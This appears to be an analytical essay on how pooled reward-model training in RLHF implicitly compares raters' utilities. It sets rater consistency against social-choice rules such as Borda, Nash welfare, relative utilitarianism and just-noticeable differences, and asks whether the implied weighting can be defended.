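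The majority's choice also has the higher average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every rater who likes A more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Suppose three equally consistent raters have preferences for A over B of −3, 0 and 3. They pick A 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time, so A gets half the labels. If everyone's preference for A rises by 0.5, the average preference rises from 0 to 0.5. The raters then pick A 8, 62 and 97 per cent of the time, and A gets 56 per cent of the labels.

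For a single pair of responses, the usual loss would give the same order. The two losses can differ when one set of scores has to fit many pairs, because the usual loss also penalizes scores that don't match the size of each majority. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace several raters' labels on a pair with the majority label before training, which discards the size of the majority. In the ideal case, the reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, a voting method known as Copeland's rule.

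The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 digital twins, which are language-model simulations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate how much weight each twin gave to various features of a response, and took the average weights as their target. They then trained reward models on simulated anonymous labels. The angle between the reward model's weights and the target was 63 degrees with the usual loss and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the model ranked differently from the target fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

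The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the twins' identities to sort them into groups. The twins' preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator can work despite some asymmetry. But the twins may disagree less than people do, since two of them typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a response. The target also assumes that every twin has a consistency of 1, so the test could not show whether the average gives each person the right weight.

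The sign estimator can fail as badly as standard training when disagreement is lopsided. In the paper's example against the usual loss, 70 per cent of raters mildly prefer A and 30 per cent strongly prefer B. Average utility favours B, but A gets 53 per cent of the labels, so the sign estimator ranks A first, as the usual loss does.

Differences in consistency need not cause errors if tired raters are equally common among those who like A more than average and those who like it less. The two groups' choices still cancel out when average utility is equal. But if the people who like A less than average are more tired, A can win a majority despite having lower average utility, and the error would not be visible in the labels.

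### The average, the product and the worst-off group

A developer who knows who made each comparison can fit a separate reward model for each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) asks how many comparisons per person this approach would need to rank options by average utility. However many comparisons a person makes, they determine that person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so the ranking can depend on how the developer sets these.

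Suppose there are two groups of raters and three responses. Response A scores 9 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, B scores 6 and 2, and C scores 3 and 3. The developer can choose the response with the highest average score, the highest product of scores (known as Nash welfare), or the highest score for the worst-off group.

| | Highest average | Highest product | Best for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
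| Original scores | A | B | C |
| 10 added to all of group 2's scores | A | A | A |
| Group 2's scores multiplied by 10 | C | B | A |

All three rows fit the same labels if group 2's consistency in the last row is a tenth of its earlier value. Averaging the groups' scores requires a common unit. Multiplying them requires a meaningful zero for each group but no common unit, because multiplying one group's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing what is best for the worst-off group requires score levels that are comparable between groups.

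*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst, minus the usual penalty, and cites Sen for the egalitarian idea. But this rule requires knowing who is worse off, which the fitted scores cannot show. If a developer set each group's zero at the starting model's performance, the rule would favour whichever group gained least from training, which may not be the group the chatbot serves worst.

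Using Nash welfare also involves an ethical judgement, even though it needs no common unit. Under this rule, doubling one group's gain exactly offsets halving another's, whether the gains are in convenience or in health. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the rule's advantage in game theory, where rescaling one player's payoffs changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum but not one based on the product. To apply the rule to raters, someone still has to decide what counts as no gain. The rule also fails if scores can be negative, since the product of two losses is positive.

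Shirali and colleagues conclude that only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which has no effect) gives a well-defined result. In Proposition 3.1, they start from the fact that labels determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. If the developer's choice must not depend on these constants, the gap between two responses' combined scores can depend only on how much each group's score differs between the two responses. The difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the combined gap must be a weighted sum of the groups' differences. This rules out Nash welfare and the worst-off rule.

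If we only had to rank the responses, an increasing function of the weighted sum, such as its exponential, would work as well. But the trained model's response probabilities depend on the size of the score gaps, and those gaps would change with the constants.

In deriving the sum under unit comparability, d'Aspremont and Gevers required that everyone's zero could move separately. Shirali and colleagues let the zeros move but keep the units fixed, because their choice formula gives everyone the same consistency. If the units could also differ, no sum that gave weight to both groups would be safe, as the last row of the table shows. The only rules left would follow a single group, as in Arrow's dictatorship.

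They recommend equal weights because any others would need a strong justification, which is reasonable if the units are already common.

Even with a shared consistency, it is hard to recover the average without fitting separate reward models. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that can do so if every type of rater labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works because, for a given pair, the chance that everyone picks A divided by the chance that everyone picks B is

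e^(c_1 × d_1 + … + c_n × d_n),

where d_i is again the amount by which rater i prefers A. Take three raters with a consistency of 1, two of whom prefer A by 0.5 while the third prefers B by 3. All three pick A 1.8 per cent of the time and B 13.6 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is −2, exactly the sum of their utility differences. But the method discards the other 85 per cent of the data, and the researchers prove that no loss of this kind can use the rest and still recover the average.

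### Floors on harm

Developers can also combine a concern for total welfare with protection for individuals. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure a person's welfare as the utility they get from a model's choices minus the utility they would get if the model tossed a coin between the two responses. They show that pooled training gives each person the same welfare as picking a random labeller for each prompt and following that labeller's choice, provided the trained model picks each response about as often as the labellers did. With a weak penalty, the model picks the higher-scoring response more often than the labellers did.

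A developer can instead maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set floor. The solution is still a weighted sum, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the results for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors removed the larger harms, but average welfare fell as the floor rose.

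A floor at zero requires no comparison between people, because whether someone does worse than a coin toss doesn't depend on their unit. The total does need a unit, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use the size of each person's fitted Bradley–Terry weights. Someone who chooses more predictably has larger weights and so counts for more. In their data on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed more in the size of their weights than in what they favoured. Some people may have had larger weights only because they answered more carefully.

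*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each person's list of weights to the same length before averaging. Like dividing bids by their standard deviation, this removes any real difference in how much people care. The paper acknowledges that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization" and that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1.

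According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), the most widely studied ways of combining people's expected-utility preferences all amount to adding up utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. A developer who scales the weights therefore chooses the rate at which one person's preferences trade off against another's.

### Whose feedback to collect

Human labels are expensive, so developers may have a language model predict what each person would prefer and pay for human labels only on some pairs. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask whose labels to buy, given that the predictions are worse for some people than for others. They define each person's utility U_i as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person. They then choose the labels that maximise a weighted sum over people of

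(U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

When ρ is 1, this is the average. As ρ approaches 0, it ranks outcomes as the product would, and at very negative values it gives the most weight to the worst-off person. At ρ = −5, the value they tested, an equal improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose U_i is 0.7 as for someone whose U_i is 0.9.

One experiment gave priority to a chosen group and to people whom the predictions represented poorly. When 20 per cent of the labels were real and the rest predicted, training closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between using only predictions and using only real labels. The people were simulated, so the "real" labels are the dataset's own.

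Accuracy has the same zero and unit for everyone, so all these sums and comparisons are meaningful. But U_i measures how well the data represent someone's preferences, not how much those preferences matter to that person. Someone with a trivial preference and someone with a vital one get the same score if their labels are equally accurate. The method can make sure the low-income students' labels are correct, but a developer still has to decide how much weight to give them relative to everyone else's.

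| Rule | Information about strength it uses | Comparison between people it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Share of labels on each pair | None to apply it; a common unit for its guarantee |
| Sign estimator | Which response has the majority in each pair | None to apply it; a common unit and symmetric disagreement to match the average |
| Average of separate scores | Size of each person's score gaps | A common unit |
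| Product of separate scores | Each person's gains in proportion to one another | No common unit, but a meaningful zero for each person |
| Worst-off group | Each group's score level | Comparable levels |
| Highest total with a floor at zero | Size of each person's gain or loss compared with a coin toss | A common unit for the total; none for the floor |
| Choosing whose labels to collect | None, only the accuracy of the labels | Comparable accuracy, which has the same scale for everyone |

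## Can the pooled weighting be defended?

Nobody chose the weighting in a pooled reward model on its merits, but it might still be right. Anyone defending it convincingly must name the unit in which they compare different raters' preferences, or explain why they need none. They must also give a reason to think that this unit tracks welfare, or that counting it equally for everyone is fair. Finally, they must defend what the training loss actually computes, not just adding up utilities in general. The loss comes close to summing each rater's consistency times their utility difference when preferences are weak, and close to counting votes when they are strong.

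### Raters as judges of quality

On one view, pooling does not compare anyone's welfare. Suppose raters are estimating a quality of the responses, such as whether a proof is valid, rather than reporting what they would like. Then u_i(A) is the same for every rater, and only the consistency c_i differs. Since all raters are estimating the same utility difference, we don't need to ask whether one rater's difference is as large as another's.

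Giving reliable raters more influence is then sound statistics. Take again the doctor and the patient, who notice a wrong dose 95 and 60 per cent of the time. Suppose they disagree about which of two answers is better, their errors are independent, and we had no earlier reason to favour either answer. Taken alone, the doctor's choice has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour and the patient's has odds of 1.5 to 1. Together, these give a 93 per cent probability that the doctor is right. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, where the doctor's label should get about seven times the weight of the patient's. This factor is correct as a weight for their evidence, although it was hard to accept as a measure of how much the dose mattered to each of them.

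A pooled reward model cannot weigh a single label in this way, because it has no record of who supplied the label. If the doctor and the patient supply one label each and disagree, the labels cancel out. With many labels, though, the model still ranks the answers correctly. If each rater supplies 100, the better answer gets 155 of the 200 labels and a score gap of 1.24. The ranking is also correct for any number of responses if all raters are estimating one quality. The better of two responses is then more likely to win against any opponent, however much the raters differ in reliability, so it has the higher Borda score.

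The model can still rank responses in the wrong order if reliable and unreliable raters compare different responses. Suppose A is better than C by 1, and B is better than C by 2. Raters with a consistency of 3 compare A with C, raters with a consistency of 0.4 compare B with C, and nobody compares A with B. The model then scores A 3 points above C and B only 0.8 points above C, so it ranks A above B, although B is better. Developers can avoid this by assigning raters to pairs at random.

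Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for treating raters as estimating one quality: the raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, they have stable views about it, and the interface does not distort their answers. Factual accuracy often meets these conditions. For example, whether a response quotes the right survival rate does not depend on who is reading it.

Judgments about tone, politics and risk often do not meet these conditions. If one rater likes to see survival rates first and another finds this cruel, both may be right about what would suit them. A partisan who always picks the answer that flatters his party is consistent, but this does not make him a better judge of political answers. And two raters may agree on how likely an answer about overdoses is to help a nurse or harm a teenager, yet disagree about whether the chatbot should give it.

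Even where raters are judging a shared quality, the pooled weighting is defensible only if their errors cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had merely been less precise in judging the same quality, removing them would have reduced the scatter without moving the average so far.

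Consistency checks also fail to detect raters who answer a different question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers next month, so weighting raters by reliability gives this person more influence than a rater who uses the intended meaning but answers less consistently.

Developers can look for signs of such differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues devised distributional preference learning, a method that estimates a spread of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They then calculated how much of the variation in utility the responses themselves explain. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for labels about helpfulness and 0.77 for labels about harmlessness, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. A low share may be a sign that raters are not all judging the same thing, but ordinary mistakes also widen the spread.

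A defender could try to turn questions of taste into questions of fact by asking raters to predict which response most users would prefer. Raters can be right or wrong about this, even when the response concerns politics. But whoever writes that instruction has already decided how to combine users' preferences. "Most users" means majority rule, under which the chatbot in the Pell Grant example would still leave out the grant. This moves the decision from the loss function to the instructions, where people can at least read it.

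### One comparison, one vote

Where raters do want different things, a developer could defend pooling on grounds of fairness instead of accuracy. Each comparison counts once, as in an election, regardless of who made it or how strongly they felt. The Borda order, which pooling produces under ideal conditions, is also better justified than most voting rules. In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that the Borda rule is the only rule for choosing winners from people's rankings that satisfies a particular set of four properties.

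- It treats all options alike.
- If there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- If two separate groups would both choose an option, the two groups together choose it as well, and they choose only options that both would have chosen.
- If, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer one as prefer the other, all the options tie.

The condition about ties requires opposing votes to count equally, however strong the preferences behind them. If half the voters mildly prefer A and the other half desperately prefer B, then A and B tie. Pooled training also ignores this difference in strength, since it produces equal scores when labels split evenly on every pair.

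Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, derives the Borda count from conditions that allow some evidence of preference strength. He considers Arrow's independence condition too strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how intensely people feel. Under his weaker condition, society's ranking of A and B can depend on which of them each person prefers and how many other options each person ranks between them.

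The number of options a rater places between two responses is evidence of how strongly the rater prefers one to the other, even if we know very little about the rater. Suppose a rater's utilities for three responses are 0, 4 and 10, but we do not know which response has which utility. If the rater places C between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 10. If C comes first, the gap is 4, and if C comes last, it is 6. With any three different numbers, the gap is largest when C is in the middle. We need only assume that, before we see the ranking, every way of assigning the numbers to the responses is equally likely. Maskin adds that we can infer nothing else of this kind. We cannot tell whether ranking C above both or below both suggests a bigger gap, since utilities of 0, 6 and 10 would reverse the 4 and the 6.

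His condition still stops one candidate from spoiling an election for another, which he regards as the main benefit of Arrow's condition. He illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries.

| 40 per cent of voters | 25 per cent of voters | 35 per cent of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

If only first choices count, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the middle group had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have won. Maskin's condition rules out this reversal, because none of these voters ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the change.

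Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets his condition, treats voters alike and options alike, and satisfies some milder requirements, including a much weaker version of Young's condition about combining groups. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, found that such extra requirements matter when there are three options, because other sensible-looking rules also meet Maskin's condition. For four or more options and a finite number of voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that Maskin's condition and equal treatment of voters and options leave only the Borda count, its reverse, and a permanent tie. If society must also follow a unanimous preference, only the Borda count remains.

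The rule that follows from these axioms involves a comparison between people, although none of the axioms mentions one. Maskin points out that one person who ranks A two places above B exactly cancels out two people who rank B one place above A. The common unit is therefore a place in a ranking, and it is fair in the sense that everyone who ranks the same options has the same number of places to assign.

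Limiting each person's influence may also be an advantage. Maskin notes that people would have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options, if a rule used the utilities they reported. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, we would not want a few raters who intensely hate a minority to outweigh the many who mildly prefer a decent answer about that group.

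This is a good case for giving people an equal voice, but pooled training weights every label equally, so a rater who labels 2,000 pairs has 40 times as many votes as one who labels 50. Developers could correct this by dividing the weight of each label by the number its rater supplied, but the pooled dataset does not record who supplied each label. Even with that correction, the chatbot's users would not have an equal voice, because most of them never label anything.

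Raters who waver also lose influence. If one rater picks A over B in 60 of 100 comparisons and another picks B in 95, they contribute a net 20 votes for A and 90 for B. A defender could reply that both raters had 100 votes and that elections also count careless ballots. That reply is reasonable when each voter gets one considered choice, but less convincing when a rater wavers because he is at the end of a long shift.

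The developers also choose the options. Suppose one rater ranks A first, C second and B last, while two others rank B first, A second and C last. A and B tie, with four Borda points each. Then suppose the language model writes two near-copies of C, and each rater places them next to the original. A gets 10 points and B gets 8, because the first rater now puts A four places above B instead of two. We learn nothing new from the copies about how strongly that rater feels. Maskin assumed that we had no prior information about how the options' utilities were related, but here we know that three of them are nearly the same.

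### Counting just-noticeable differences

The gap between adjacent places in a ranking can correspond to a large difference in utility or a tiny one. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring the difference in units of the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive. He thought that we should count this unit as equal for everyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed the idea in 1975, and Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa gave it a new foundation in 2019.

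In a later comment on their paper, Ng explains the idea with a cup of coffee. Someone may be indifferent between 2 spoons of sugar and 1.9, and between 1.9 and 1.8, but still prefer 2 to 1.8. The usual theory of preference does not allow this, because it treats indifference as transitive. People's limited sensitivity gives utility a natural unit, the just-noticeable difference. Doubling all the numbers that describe how much this person likes sugar in coffee does not change the number of just-noticeable differences between two cups.

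This offers an answer to Robbins, who thought that no observation could show whether a pound was worth more to a poor man than to a rich one. Suppose both men notice a change in income once it reaches 1 per cent. The man with £1,000 a year then notices a change of £10, while the man with £100 notices a change of £1, so an extra pound counts ten times as much for the poorer man. If the rich man noticed changes of 0.1 per cent, he would count as having ten times the capacity for satisfaction, and the pound would be worth the same to both.

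Argenziano and Gilboa derive the sum of utilities from an axiom they call Consistency. If only one person's goods change, society prefers whatever that person prefers, and if that person cannot tell the difference, it makes no difference to society either. One noticeable improvement for any person is therefore one noticeable improvement for society, whatever other people have. If we raise one person by three such steps and another by two, society rises by five. On any scale for person i's utility, let δ_i be the smallest difference that person notices. Social welfare is then

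W = u_1/δ_1 + … + u_n/δ_n.

Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism because the δ_i can differ, while Ng calls his own result unweighted. Ng shows that the two results are the same, since he had measured each person's utility in units of that person's δ_i.

Ng's own 1975 axiom was that society prefers x to y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. With two people, this means a noticeable gain for one outweighs a loss the other does not notice. Since this holds whichever person gains, a just-noticeable difference must count the same for both.

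Argenziano and Gilboa object that taking a cent from someone who doesn't notice and giving it to someone who does would count as an improvement under this axiom, though it feels like deception. They also describe a scheme that takes a cent from each of many people to make one person rich. Ng replies that his axiom does not support this scheme, because only one person would noticeably gain. He accepts the transfer between two people as a real improvement if it has no other bad effects, and points out that it also counts as an improvement under Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum of utilities.

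Counting just-noticeable differences comes closer to the logistic formula than any other principle in welfare economics. The formula has no sharp threshold for noticing a difference, but we can call a difference just noticeable if the rater picks the response he prefers 73 per cent of the time. That difference is 1/c_i on rater i's scale of utility, so c_i × (u_i(A) − u_i(B)) is the number of just-noticeable differences by which the rater prefers A. When all raters are close to indifferent, the pooled score gap is the average of these numbers, weighted by how many labels each rater supplies. Ng thinks that market data are usually too coarse to measure such small differences and that experiments may be necessary. Asking a rater to compare two similar responses resembles such an experiment.

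It is harder to show that the unit tracks welfare. A wine taster may distinguish twenty grades of quality between a table wine and a great one, while her guest distinguishes two. If we count these grades, serving the great wine benefits her ten times as much as it benefits him. A defender can reply that we should count noticeable increases in pleasure, not in quality, and that she may notice many differences that give her no extra pleasure. But we cannot tell these two kinds of increase apart from labels, as the case of the doctor and the patient shows. Some people may also feel few gradations of pleasure, each of them large. Consistency rules this out by assumption, since it makes any difference that one person can just notice equal to any difference that another person can just notice.

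Consistency is also less plausible for chatbots than for groceries. Ng notes that this condition assumes people care only about their own private goods and that nothing they share with others changes. But one chatbot serves all its users, and raters often judge answers meant for other people. Ng proposes holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods, but concedes that this requires more than data on what consumers choose.

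Pooling also departs from this principle when differences are large. Suppose three raters supply equal numbers of labels. Two of them prefer A by 1.5 just-noticeable differences each, and the third prefers B by 30. The sum of just-noticeable differences favours B by 27. But the first two pick A 82 per cent of the time, and the third can at most pick B every time, so A wins with 55 per cent of the labels.

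The result would be different if raters compared only responses that were nearly alike. Suppose a series of responses leads from A to B in 30 small steps. At each step, the third rater prefers the response closer to B by 1 just-noticeable difference, and the other two prefer the one closer to A by 0.05. The response closer to B then gets 57 per cent of the labels at every step. The 30 score gaps add up to 8.3 in favour of B, close to the raters' average preference of 9. The same three people, with the same preferences, produce opposite rankings depending on which pairs they see. To defend pooling on this ground, a developer would need many such comparisons, and for most pairs of responses no such series exists in the data.

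### Giving everyone the same range

We could give everyone's preferences the same total size instead of counting what people notice. Relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended in 1999, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds up the utilities. This removes the hidden factor that worried Jevons, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a thousand no longer changes the result, so more excitable people don't get more influence. A similar method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which makes the result depend less on one very bad option.

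When raters always pick the response they prefer, pooling does something close to this. The percentiles behind the Borda score cover the same range for everyone, but they change the distances between responses. In the earlier example where 60 per cent of raters gave response A a utility of 10, the Borda order puts B first. If we instead rescale each rater's utilities so that their worst response is 0 and their best is 1, keeping the relative distances between responses, A averages 0.60, B 0.43 and C 0.30. A then comes first, as it does with average utility.

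Pooling also does not give indecisive raters the same range as decisive ones. When raters cared about features such as brevity and warmth, the most decisive raters had nearly equal influence, as a rule of equal variances would require. But a rater with a decisiveness of 0.1 had only about a sixteenth as much influence as they did. If that rater is indecisive only because he is tired, equal variances would restore his influence.

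The main objection to equal ranges is that they give too much weight to people who care little about anything at stake. Suppose one man uses a chatbot to settle arguments about football and another uses it to manage his insulin. The first slightly prefers chatty answers, while the second needs plain ones to avoid a dangerous mistake. If we set each man's worst response to 0 and his best to 1, the two preferences count equally.

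A relative utilitarian can reply that we should measure each person's range over everything that could happen in their life, not just over a chatbot's responses. A chatty answer is then a tiny part of the football fan's range, while a dangerous insulin dose is a large part of the other man's. This deals with the example, but raters compare only chatbot responses, so we can't tell from their labels how much of that wider range the difference between two responses covers.

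The reply also does not resolve the case of someone to whom nothing in life matters much, since that person's range would still count in full. A relative utilitarian might accept this, because choices alone could not distinguish such a person from one who feels everything intensely, and it may be fair to give every life the same weight. This is a plausible view of fairness, but under it the weighting is no longer meant to measure how much welfare each person has.

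### When utilities share a unit

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, an economics paper from August 2026, gives a formal account of what it means for utilities to share a unit. There must be some kind of change to the world that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever the starting point. The simplest example is an extra unit of a good that everyone values equally, however much they already have. The change could also be one per cent more of everything, or a shift in probability from bad outcomes to good ones.

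The paper proves that, under a mild regularity condition, a set of utilities has such a unit exactly when, in every possible state of society, some small change would raise every utility at the same rate. Each person's gradient lists the rates at which that person's utility rises with each feature of the state. The utilities fail this test if, in some state, we can multiply the gradients by numbers that add up to 1 and get a total of zero.

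The numbers that pooling compares across raters can easily fail to be comparable. Suppose two raters have the same tastes, but one is tired and half as consistent as the other. If we set both raters' consistency to 1, every improvement appears to be worth twice as much to the alert rater. No change raises both utilities by the same amount, so they have no common unit.

By the same argument, one person cannot, on this definition, care ten times as much about everything as another person with the same tastes, because their utilities would then share no unit. Many people would consider such a difference possible. The test is therefore better at detecting inconsistency than at measuring how strongly people feel. The paper acknowledges this limit and does not claim that comparable utilities measure the satisfaction people actually experience.

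Some groups of raters have no common unit. If the chatbot can give only responses A and B, and two raters disagree about which is better, any shift in probability towards one response helps one rater and hurts the other. Other groups have several possible units. Suppose rater 1 gives A and B utilities of 3 and 2, rater 2 gives them 5 and 9, and both give 0 to a third response, which is gibberish. Replacing gibberish with either A or B helps both raters, so either improvement can serve as the unit.

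| Improvement that counts as 1 for both raters | Rater 1's preference for A over B | Rater 2's preference for B over A | Response with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gibberish to A | 0.33 | 0.80 | B |
| From gibberish to B | 0.50 | 0.44 | A |

Both units pass the test, but they lead to opposite answers. The paper concludes that choosing between valid units requires further economic or moral considerations. For example, if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, relative utilitarianism uses the difference in utility between them as its unit.

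Measures of welfare in money can fail the test. A money-metric utility is the income someone would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. The paper's example has three households that consume two goods and differ in how much they like each. It uses the same reference prices for all three. When each household has one unit of each good, a small change that raises the first and third households' money measures by equal amounts raises the second's by 11 per cent more, so no small change raises all three equally.

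This can change which policy looks better. The paper compares two taxes that raise the same revenue, one on the first good and one on the second. The sum of the money measures falls by 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the utilities pass the test. Their sum falls by 0.65 under the first tax and 0.88 under the second, so the first looks better. Developers who ask raters for their willingness to pay therefore cannot assume that using dollars for everyone solves the problem.

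Ng defends adding up money on different grounds. He accepts that a dollar is usually worth more to the poor, but would leave equality to general taxes and benefits. Suppose a project gains the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. If the government also takes $7 million from the rich and gives the poor $6 million, each group ends up $1 million better off. Ng argues that this achieves any given degree of equality at a lower cost than giving extra weight to the poor in every decision. But someone must adjust the taxes and benefits, and no developer controls them. If a low-income student never hears about a grant because richer customers bid against mentioning it, the student may get nothing in return.

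### An openly stated postulate

Robbins would have let a developer assume that all raters have an equal capacity for satisfaction, provided the developer stated the assumption and defended it on moral grounds. This has clear advantages over claiming to have measured people's welfare. If several units are valid, someone has to choose one, and people can challenge a choice made publicly. Equal capacity is also an appealing choice, since most people would reject a chatbot whose developer announced that some users' satisfaction mattered less than others'.

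Assuming that raters have equal capacity for satisfaction does not justify pooling. Suppose two raters have the same capacity and the same amount at stake, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. The two responses should then tie. The first rater is alert and picks A 95 per cent of the time, while the second is tired and picks B only 60 per cent of the time. If each supplies the same number of labels, A gets 67.5 per cent of the pooled labels and scores 0.73 higher than B. Pooling lets the difference in consistency affect the result, so a developer who believes in equal capacity has a reason to correct for it.

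To defend the standard method, the developer would have to claim either that all raters are equally consistent, which is probably false, or that a preference matters in proportion to how reliably a rater's choices reflect it, which would be hard to defend in public.

Even if raters were equally consistent, their equal capacity would be a reason to add up their utilities without a cap. The chatbot would then mention the Pell Grant, whereas the pooled score is still higher when it leaves the grant out.
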